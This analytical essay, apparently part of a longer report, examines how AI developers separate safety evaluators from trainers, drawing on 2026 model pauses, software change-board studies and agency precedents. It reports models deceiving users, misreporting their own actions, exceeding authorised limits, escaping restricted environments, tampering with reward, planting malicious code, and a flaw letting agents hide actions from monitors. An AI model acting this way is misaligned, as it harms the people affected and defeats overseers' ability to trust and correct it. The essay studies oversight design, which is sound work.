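On September 28, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the hold that most resembles a compliance verdict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу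 безопасности* (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI will study the causes and use the model as a base for further training.

OpenAI made this announcement one day before its annual developers' conference, when it would have liked to have a new model to show. Its safety teams had reported to the head of research since July, so the decision is some evidence that such teams can still block a product. However, the company was under heavy public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and one refusal doesn't show how many doubtful models it approved. Holding the model back also cost OpenAI less than cancelling a product usually does. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and said more would come soon.

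### Separating the cost of caution from the cost of separation

A delay can come from caution, when a developer takes time to gather evidence or build safeguards, or from separation, when one team waits for another to learn the case, reach a verdict or settle a disagreement. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same people doing both jobs to the same standard and attribute any delay that remains to caution.

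| Work held back in 2026 | Length | Would a combined team with the same standard have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards recent training | 3 days of training | No |
| Anthropic freezes its environments | About a month | Mostly not, though owners might have judged flags faster |
| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face attack | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | No |
| Anthropic pauses riskier environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Mostly not |
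| OpenAI pauses training in September | 11 days | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date | No |

The table relies on the companies' own accounts, which may leave out arguments between teams. But nearly all the time they describe went into engineering, such as isolating computers and patching software, that somebody would have had to do however the teams were organized. OpenAI lost weeks even though it had put safety under research shortly before.

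Anthropic's check on its environments is the closest case to a delay caused by separation. Special teams monitored environments that other people had built, and a person had to judge each one that the software flagged. By spring, faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or repair them. As a hypothetical example, if the software flagged ten environments a week and reviewers could judge only eight, 20 would be waiting after ten weeks, and the next to arrive would wait two and a half weeks.

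People who had built the environments might have judged them faster because they already knew how the environments worked, but they would also have had a reason to call their own work sound. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training too long. It didn't say whether those reviewers had built the environments, so the mistakes could have come from self-interest or a lack of knowledge. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning and working more closely with the environments' owners, which addresses both possibilities.

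The company also tested how much damage such environments can do. Researchers deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted computer, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, didn't behave as badly. The faults were far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a single mistaken dismissal would do. But the results are a reason to accept slower review of environments that look suspicious.

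Separate reviewers may not delay a correction at all if they work while it is being made. Anthropic had already tightened its restrictions and resumed outside security tests when it signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the break-ins for at least eight weeks. In October METR and another group, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards. The repairs did not wait for the outsiders' approval, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the patches, so nobody independent had confirmed that they worked.

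METR's investigation even helped Anthropic notice a fault sooner. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, had found three break-ins. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The fourth break-in had gone undiscovered for about seven months, far longer than any of the pauses. In the earlier worked example, the faults that lasted longest did most of the harm.

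Speed also made the first diagnosis less accurate. On July 30, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The early account was still useful because it let the company notify the organizations affected. A developer can publish a provisional diagnosis quickly and let a separate team correct it, as long as nobody treats the first version as final.

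Delaying a new model out of caution sometimes also delays a correction, leaving people with a model that behaves worse. In one of OpenAI's tests, its released model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. People kept using Sol while OpenAI held Astra back. However, OpenAI tested Sol without its usual safeguards, and Astra's greater hacking ability was a good reason to wait.

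When several teams share a decision, what happens if they disagree may matter more than how many teams there are. Under a monitoring rule that OpenAI introduced in the summer, a likely serious violation alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an unresolved dispute leads to a pause. If all three had to agree before stopping anything, the activity would continue during a dispute.

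### Approval boards at software companies

Many software companies send changes for review before release to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote them. In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams needing outside approval released less often, took longer to release each change, and took longer to recover from failures. They found no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that failed. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* dates the underlying surveys to 2014–2017.

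DORA, the research program behind these surveys, reached a similar result in 2019. Its *Streamlining change approval* explains how a board might even make failures more likely. When each approval takes weeks, teams save up their changes and release them together, and a larger release has more ways to go wrong. DORA says its data supported this explanation, and it warns that reviewers far from the work may not understand what a change will do.

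The explanation fits the GPT-4o update, in which changes that had looked good individually went wrong together. A release with n changes has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interact badly, so three changes make 3 pairs and ten make 45. A slow compliance team could lead trainers to put more changes in each release, which would make it harder for the team to work out which change had caused a fault.

DORA accepts the rule that somebody other than the author must approve each change, and recommends a colleague from the same team, supported by automated tests. This keeps some separation but gives up the separate reporting line, which matters if the worry is that the whole team wants the release to go ahead.

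Some boards may add delay without much scrutiny. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards at financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. But a high approval rate could also be a sign that a board is working, because staff may prepare a change better when they know a board will review it. *The New Change Management*, by the consultancy Forrester, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and failure rates, but effective management of changes was associated with much better availability of services. Forrester criticized companies for applying heavy review to low-risk changes.

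These are correlations, and companies often add approvals because their systems have been failing. Suppose a board cuts the share of changes that fail from 20% to 15% at companies with fragile software, while companies with sturdy software have no board and a 15% failure rate. A survey would show the same failure rate in both groups, even though the boards had prevented a quarter of the failures at the companies that used them. The finding on speed is less open to this objection because waiting for a board takes time, though fragile systems may also slow a team for other reasons.

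### Who worked on the code in Windows Vista

The best-known study of organization and software faults concerns who writes code. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether the organization chart could predict which of Windows Vista's compiled files, or binaries, would fail in the six months after release. It covered 3,404 binaries containing more than 50 million lines of code by several thousand engineers.

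The researchers calculated eight measures for each file, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, and how many parts of the organization had contributed. Another was the lowest level of the organization chart at which one manager's staff had made at least three quarters of the edits. Suppose 32 engineers made 250 edits to a file, and 190 of the edits came from one small group. The file has a clear owner, so somebody is likely to understand a risky repair. If the edits had come evenly from three divisions, only a very senior manager would oversee the people who made three quarters of them, and that manager might know little about the code.

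The researchers used two thirds of the files to build a statistical model and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They also built models from more familiar measures of code:

| What the model used | Share of files predicted to fail that did (precision) | Share of failing files that it found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of recent change | 78.6% | 79.9% |
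| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational measures did best on both counts, even against the number of bugs Microsoft had already found. But the study covered a single product and can't establish that the structure caused the failures, since difficult files may attract engineers from many groups. The researchers also tested each kind of measure in a separate model, so the study doesn't show how much the organization chart adds for two files that are equally complex and have changed equally often.

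The study measured who edited the files, and evaluators don't edit anything, so it shouldn't be cited against independent evaluators. It is more relevant to training. Several groups may each add a reward signal or a set of environments to the same model, as several groups added code to the same Vista file, and there may be no manager close to the work who understands the combination. Anthropic blamed part of its trouble before the April freeze on messy code that had accumulated over time. A single owner for each model's training might prevent some of these faults, and a separate team could still test the result.

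### Why the software findings transfer only partly

An advisory board usually judges a change from other people's descriptions of it. A compliance team can run the model and produce evidence that the trainers lacked, so it has a better chance of lowering the failure rate than the boards in the surveys did. If it only read the trainers' summaries, it would be much like a board, and the surveys would be a reason to doubt that it would lower the failure rate.

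The surveys also count only failures that somebody noticed. Customers complain within minutes when a payment system crashes, but a model's flattery can please the people it harms, as the A/B test of GPT-4o suggests, so its developer might never record it as a failure. If outside reviewers are most useful for faults like this, a survey of failure rates would miss much of their value.

DORA's recommended alternative, review by a colleague, is also harder to apply to models. A colleague can read a few dozen lines of changed code and often see what they will do. Nobody can do that with the billions of numbers inside a trained model. Reading a change to the training recipe is a poor substitute, since even experienced researchers have failed to predict the effects of training text. Reviewers therefore depend on tests, and GPT-4o passed its tests. This makes independent testing more useful for a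 model than for most software, where a colleague's reading provides a second safeguard.

A wait of several days matters much less to a developer that updates a model every ten weeks than to a software team that may release changes many times a day. But the difference is shrinking if Chen is right that OpenAI now trains and releases models much more often.

Quick recovery helps less when the harm is permanent. DORA's approach suits services where engineers can detect a bad change and reverse it, which is roughly what OpenAI did in April 2025. During one of Anthropic's security tests, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public library that software developers around the world use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Restoring an earlier version of Mythos 5 would not have undone the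 installations or the break-in.

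## Arrangements that keep knowledge and still separate judgment

Agencies have tried several ways of getting expert help to a decision maker without letting an advocate lobby in private. Shulman compared them in 1981, and each has a rough equivalent at an AI developer:

| Arrangement at an agency | What it keeps | Rough equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude only the staff who worked on the case | Advice from everyone else | Exclude a model's trainers from the verdict, but open their records to evaluators |
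| Put advice on the record | The knowledge of people close to the case | Trainers advise in writing, in a log that others can read |
| Keep a permanent separate staff | A line that everyone knows in advance | People who never train models hold a secret set of test questions |
| Ask a neutral panel of experts | Technical analysis without an advocate | Staff restore the earlier model at once, and people who didn't build the faulty one review it afterward |

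### Excluding people but not records

The 1946 Act excludes people who have taken a side, but not their files. If a developer did the same, evaluators could still read a model's training records. The successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game relied heavily on such records. Sharing the records also causes no delay if evaluators get access before the review starts.

The evaluators could still consult researchers from other teams, but some of those researchers would have the same boss as the trainers. Shulman considered the equivalent case at an agency, where a staff member advises the judge but reports to a supervisor who argued the case. Such an adviser might stress the supervisor's arguments to win favor. Shulman would still usually allow the advice, because otherwise the judge must go without help or the agency must pay for a second staff of experts. He also thought secrecy offered some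 protection, since the supervisor should never learn what the adviser said.

### Advice that others can read

In 1977 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, barred supervisors from advising its members on a case if any of the supervisors' subordinates had taken part in the hearing, even if the supervisors had not. Within about a year it decided the rule was keeping useful policy advice from its members. It then let uninvolved supervisors advise on rates and initial licenses, as long as the advice went on the record and the parties could reply in writing.

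An AI developer could extend this method to trainers. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model overpraised the user in 40 of 500 conversations. A trainer writes that 25 of the 40 came from a faulty test prompt, which included an instruction to be encouraging. The evaluator can correct the prompt and run those 25 again. If the trainer adds that the other 15 are too mild to matter, readers of the log can see that this opinion comes from someone with a stake in the result. Evaluators can keep testing while they wait for the trainers' comments, so a one-day limit on comments may add no delay.

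The Board could rely on the opposing parties to answer one-sided advice. A developer usually has no opposing party, because users never see the log. The developer would have to ask someone, such as whoever wrote the rule or an outside evaluator, to read the trainers' comments and challenge them.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader record, covering every consequential decision at an AI developer. Staff would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterward. An independent supervisor would see the full record, while the public would see a summary that left out the objectors' names to protect junior staff. Withholding those names from the trainers' managers as well would restore some of the secrecy that Shulman valued. Three of the four authors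 work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

Such a record would have to describe what each person did. *Separation of Functions at the FERC* points out that a supervisor's signature on a brief may mean that he ran the case or that he barely looked at it, and that outsiders can't easily tell which. The signatures on a model's launch approval could be just as uninformative.

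### A permanent line

Some agencies barred whole offices from advising decision makers, instead of working out case by case who had been involved. This prevents accidental contact, because everyone knows in advance whom they may talk to. It also excludes many knowledgeable people who had no part in the case.

A rule that separates staff from decision-makers can leave out people with a stake in the decision. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957, as it prepared for its first contested licensing case, it barred its entire licensing division from advising the commissioners, but staff who promoted nuclear power or worked on military programs generally remained free to advise them. A developer would make the same mistake if it kept evaluators away from trainers but let them consult product managers waiting to launch the model.

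In 1974 Congress split the agency in two. The promotional and military staff went to a new energy research agency, while the NRC kept the licensing staff and the old rules. Its commissioners therefore had even fewer technical staff to consult, although the rules were no stricter. A developer that reorganizes as often as OpenAI would need to check after each change who is still available to advise.

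The FCC's rules on which staff could advise the commissioners varied with the type of case. By 1981 its broadcasting bureau, whose cases often depended on non-technical facts, could not advise the commissioners once the agency had scheduled a hearing. The bureau that handled telephone rates could, apart from any staff who argued the case, because the commissioners needed its technical help. Shulman found few complaints that the broadcasting rule deprived the commissioners of information or that the telephone rule was unfair. He thought permanent separation worked best where agencies had plenty of other staff to consult or faced few complex technical questions. An AI developer has few other staff to consult and faces many complex technical questions.

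Permanent separation suits secret test questions, because a question loses most of its value if trainers learn it, and a researcher who had no part in this model may train the next one. A developer could have a few people write and keep the questions, and never let those people train models. They could still read all the training records, and other evaluators could talk freely with trainers about everything except the questions. The developer would lose little expertise, and the release wouldn't be delayed if the questions were ready before the model was. If a question writer later joined a training team, the developer would have to replace the questions that person knew.

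### The Seabrook panel

The Public Service Company of New Hampshire wanted to cool its planned nuclear plant at Seabrook with seawater and return the water to the sea 39°F warmer. It needed an exemption from the EPA's standards, which meant proving that fish and other wildlife would be safe. The EPA's regional head approved the plan in 1975 but rejected it in November 1976, after formal hearings. One reason was that the company had supplied too little data on how much heat local species could tolerate.

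The company appealed to the EPA's new national head, Douglas Costle, who asked six of the agency's own experts to review the technical evidence. They met over four days and concluded that the company had proved its case on all but one point. Costle asked the company for more information on that point and then approved the plan.

In the federal appeals case *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (First Circuit, 1978), opponents of the plant argued that Costle should not have used the panel and that it had relied on information from outside the hearing. The court accepted the use of the panel because agencies exist partly to apply specialists' knowledge to difficult problems, and because Costle still made the decision. But the panel had filled the gap in the company's data with scientific literature that nobody had presented at the hearing, and Costle had relied on this. The court said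 the experts could supply such information "as witnesses, but not as deciders", and sent the case back.

Costle held a new hearing at which the experts testified and opponents could cross-examine them. As described earlier, he also told EPA staff not to argue for any particular result. Opponents objected that the EPA was a party to the case, that a party must take a side, and that the agency could not protect the environment without taking one. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979), the First Circuit answered that someone can take part in a proceeding without taking a side, and that the EPA need not oppose every applicant. The staff had questioned witnesses, and its experts had offered views on both sides. Costle found that the evidence would have been no more complete if the staff had taken a position, though he was judging his own instruction.

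The arrangement preserved expertise, but the panel's mistake caused delay, and nearly 15 months passed between the two rulings. Experts who review an AI model could make the same mistake by drawing on their memory of another model's tests. They should write down any fact they remember from those tests and rely on, so that trainers and evaluators can challenge it before anyone decides.

The choice of experts can also affect the outcome. According to Time's *The Endless Seabrook Saga*, three experts from outside the EPA had agreed with the refusal in a study just before Costle took office, and he then formed a new panel entirely from the agency's staff. The new panel may have been right, but an executive who dislikes a verdict shouldn't be able to pick new reviewers. A developer should therefore choose its panel, or a way of drawing one at random, before testing begins.

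Staff may also find it hard to be neutral. When the FCC investigated AT&T's telephone rates in the 1960s, it wanted its staff to advise on the decision, so it told them not to act as advocates. Commissioner Loevinger objected that they had already filed a report urging the investigation. The EPA made a neutral panel part of its regular procedure for water permits in 1978, but Shulman reported in 1981 that the agency had never really used the procedure.

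### Rolling back first

A panel takes time to reach a decision, so a developer would do best to stop the harm before the panel starts. Staff on call could restore the previous model as soon as an evaluator reported a serious fault. The panel would then work out what went wrong and whether the update could return.

In the earlier worked example, the separate team with access to training information took 15 days to repair a fault, and the expected harm was 29.4 units. If staff could end the harm within two days by rolling back, the expected harm would fall to 18.9. The same power would reduce the combined team's expected harm only from 36.5 to 34.6, because that team would still ignore many of the faults it spotted. Without rollbacks, the combined team did better whenever unrepaired faults lasted less than about 50 days. If both teams could roll back quickly, the combined team would do better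 only if unrepaired faults lasted less than two days.

Some rollbacks would prove unnecessary. Suppose a faulty update does 1 unit of harm a day, while a sound one is better than the old model by 0.1 units a day. Rolling back is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 9%. If a sound update would be better by a full unit a day, for example because it repaired some other serious fault, the threshold rises to 50%. A rollback doesn't help if the earlier model has the same fault.

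### Evaluators inside the company

Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. They also report tensions over what evaluators may publish and doubts about whether evaluators will have enough information and time.

Embedded evaluators could address both complaints about separation. They could read the records and question trainers while a model was still in training, so they would need less time to learn about it at the end and might notice warning signs sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider who knew the systems might have asked about the traffic earlier, though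 she might also have accepted her colleagues' explanation.

The pledges leave independence less certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it lacks three features that make such supervision work:

- The bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor.
- The supervisor can escalate a concern in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order.
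- The supervisor can ultimately force the bank to act, for example by freezing a product.

They also note that no developer appeared to have named an outsider with the power to stop anything.

The new state laws on independent evaluation do little to fill this gap, since neither California's nor Illinois's would require a developer to have someone check whether its assistant flatters people. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the framework that California passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation but does not require any developer to hire an evaluator. The Illinois law will require annual outside audits from 2028, but only of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk.

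Kalkar and colleagues also argue that an evaluator's findings should apply only to the model version they tested. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about five times a year, so an annual test would cover about one version in five. Evaluators who are always present could test every version.

### Power to stop, with time limits

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn embedded evaluators into supervisors. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the supervisors. A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit on each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would hold the power to stop a short, published list of actions:

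- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a restricted test environment

The time limits would address the complaint about delay, as long as everyone knows what happens when one expires. If the limits were one, three and five days, a dispute could last nine days, or about 13% of the ten weeks between GPT-4o's updates. The developer has a reason to use all nine days if the disputed activity continues in the meantime, while the supervisor has little reason to hurry if it stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, which would limit the harm one supervisor's mistake could do.

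None of the three actions is a rollback, but the rule on releases could delay a repair if the corrected model is above the capability threshold. A developer could avoid this by agreeing on a faster review for updates that only correct a fault and add no new abilities.

A power to stop is also worth little if nobody dares to use it. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask developers to disclose whether anyone has used or tested the power. They also want supervisors to record decisions not to act.

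One proposal is for developers to publish two durations for each new model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand. This would give outsiders some evidence about how much time checking takes, which they now have to infer from companies' accounts of their pauses, though a review's length would not show how good it was. Developers would also say in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next major step, such as training a successor.

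Nobody has tried the whole plan. A developer could publish its records and durations on its own, but the first company to accept a binding stop would be at a disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. They expect voluntary contracts to bind only willing companies and think lasting oversight will need legislation.

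### NASA's three kinds of independence

Rosenbacke and colleagues take their test of independence from NASA. When a software failure could endanger astronauts, a separate team checks the software, under separate managers and with a separate budget, which makes it technically, managerially and financially independent. A team without technical independence may repeat the builders' assumptions. If the managers aren't separate, a manager responsible for the launch may decide what the team checks or when it has checked enough. If the budget isn't separate, whoever controls it can shrink the team after an unwelcome finding.

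None of the three requires the checkers to know less than the builders, so an AI developer could adopt all three without an information wall. OpenAI's safety teams have lacked managerial independence since July 2026, when they began reporting to an executive who also runs research. Evaluators whom a developer hires and pays lack financial independence, no matter how good their access is.

NASA's example shows how to organize such checking but not whether it is worth the money, which depends on what the checkers cost and how many faults they catch that the builders would have missed. Suppose an independent team at an AI developer costs $6 million a year and reports 60 faults, 48 of which the developer's own tests had already found. The team has found 12 new faults at $500,000 each. Counting all 60 would understate that cost as $100,000. A developer can calculate this correctly only if both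 groups record when they found each fault.

### Evaluators who come to think like the developer

An embedded evaluator depends on the developer for access and probably for much of her understanding of the model. She may also want to work there one day. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms, declarations of interest, outside technical advice, and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the developer. They concede that their rules would reduce the evaluator's dependence and make it visible but could not end it.

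Fixed terms reduce how much evaluators benefit from the knowledge they gain by being embedded. If an evaluator needs six months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up a quarter of a two-year term or half of a one-year term. Overlapping terms would help by letting the departing evaluator teach her successor, though she might also pass on her assumptions.

A developer could test for a shared outlook by occasionally giving the same model to outsiders who have never worked there. The embedded evaluators should find more faults, since they know more. But serious faults that the outsiders reported and the embedded evaluators had seen and dismissed would be a warning sign.

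Kalkar and colleagues worry that if outside evaluation comes to mean working inside a developer on the developer's terms, it may serve mainly the developer's purposes. An evaluator might carefully check whether the assistant follows the specification but stop asking whether people who use the assistant in a hospital or a school need something the specification leaves out.

### Too few qualified people

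All of these arrangements need people who understand how developers build models, and there are not many. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity. Participants said that estimating catastrophic risks requires people who know both a risk area and AI development well, and that such people are rare. They also worried that AI evaluation has too few resources to keep up with new risks. Judging whether an assistant flatters its users takes less specialized knowledge, but finding out why it does takes much of the same expertise.

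The shortage makes some safeguards harder to maintain than others. A permanent team of test writers and a waiting period for supervisors both take people away from other work. Open records and written advice let trainers share what they know without leaving their jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread, which would ease the shortage over time.

Workshop participants also discussed using AI models in place of human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as the ones being assessed. A compliance team that filled staffing gaps with AI models would have the shared blind spots described earlier. Using another company's models would probably reduce them, but models trained on similar text may still fail in similar ways.
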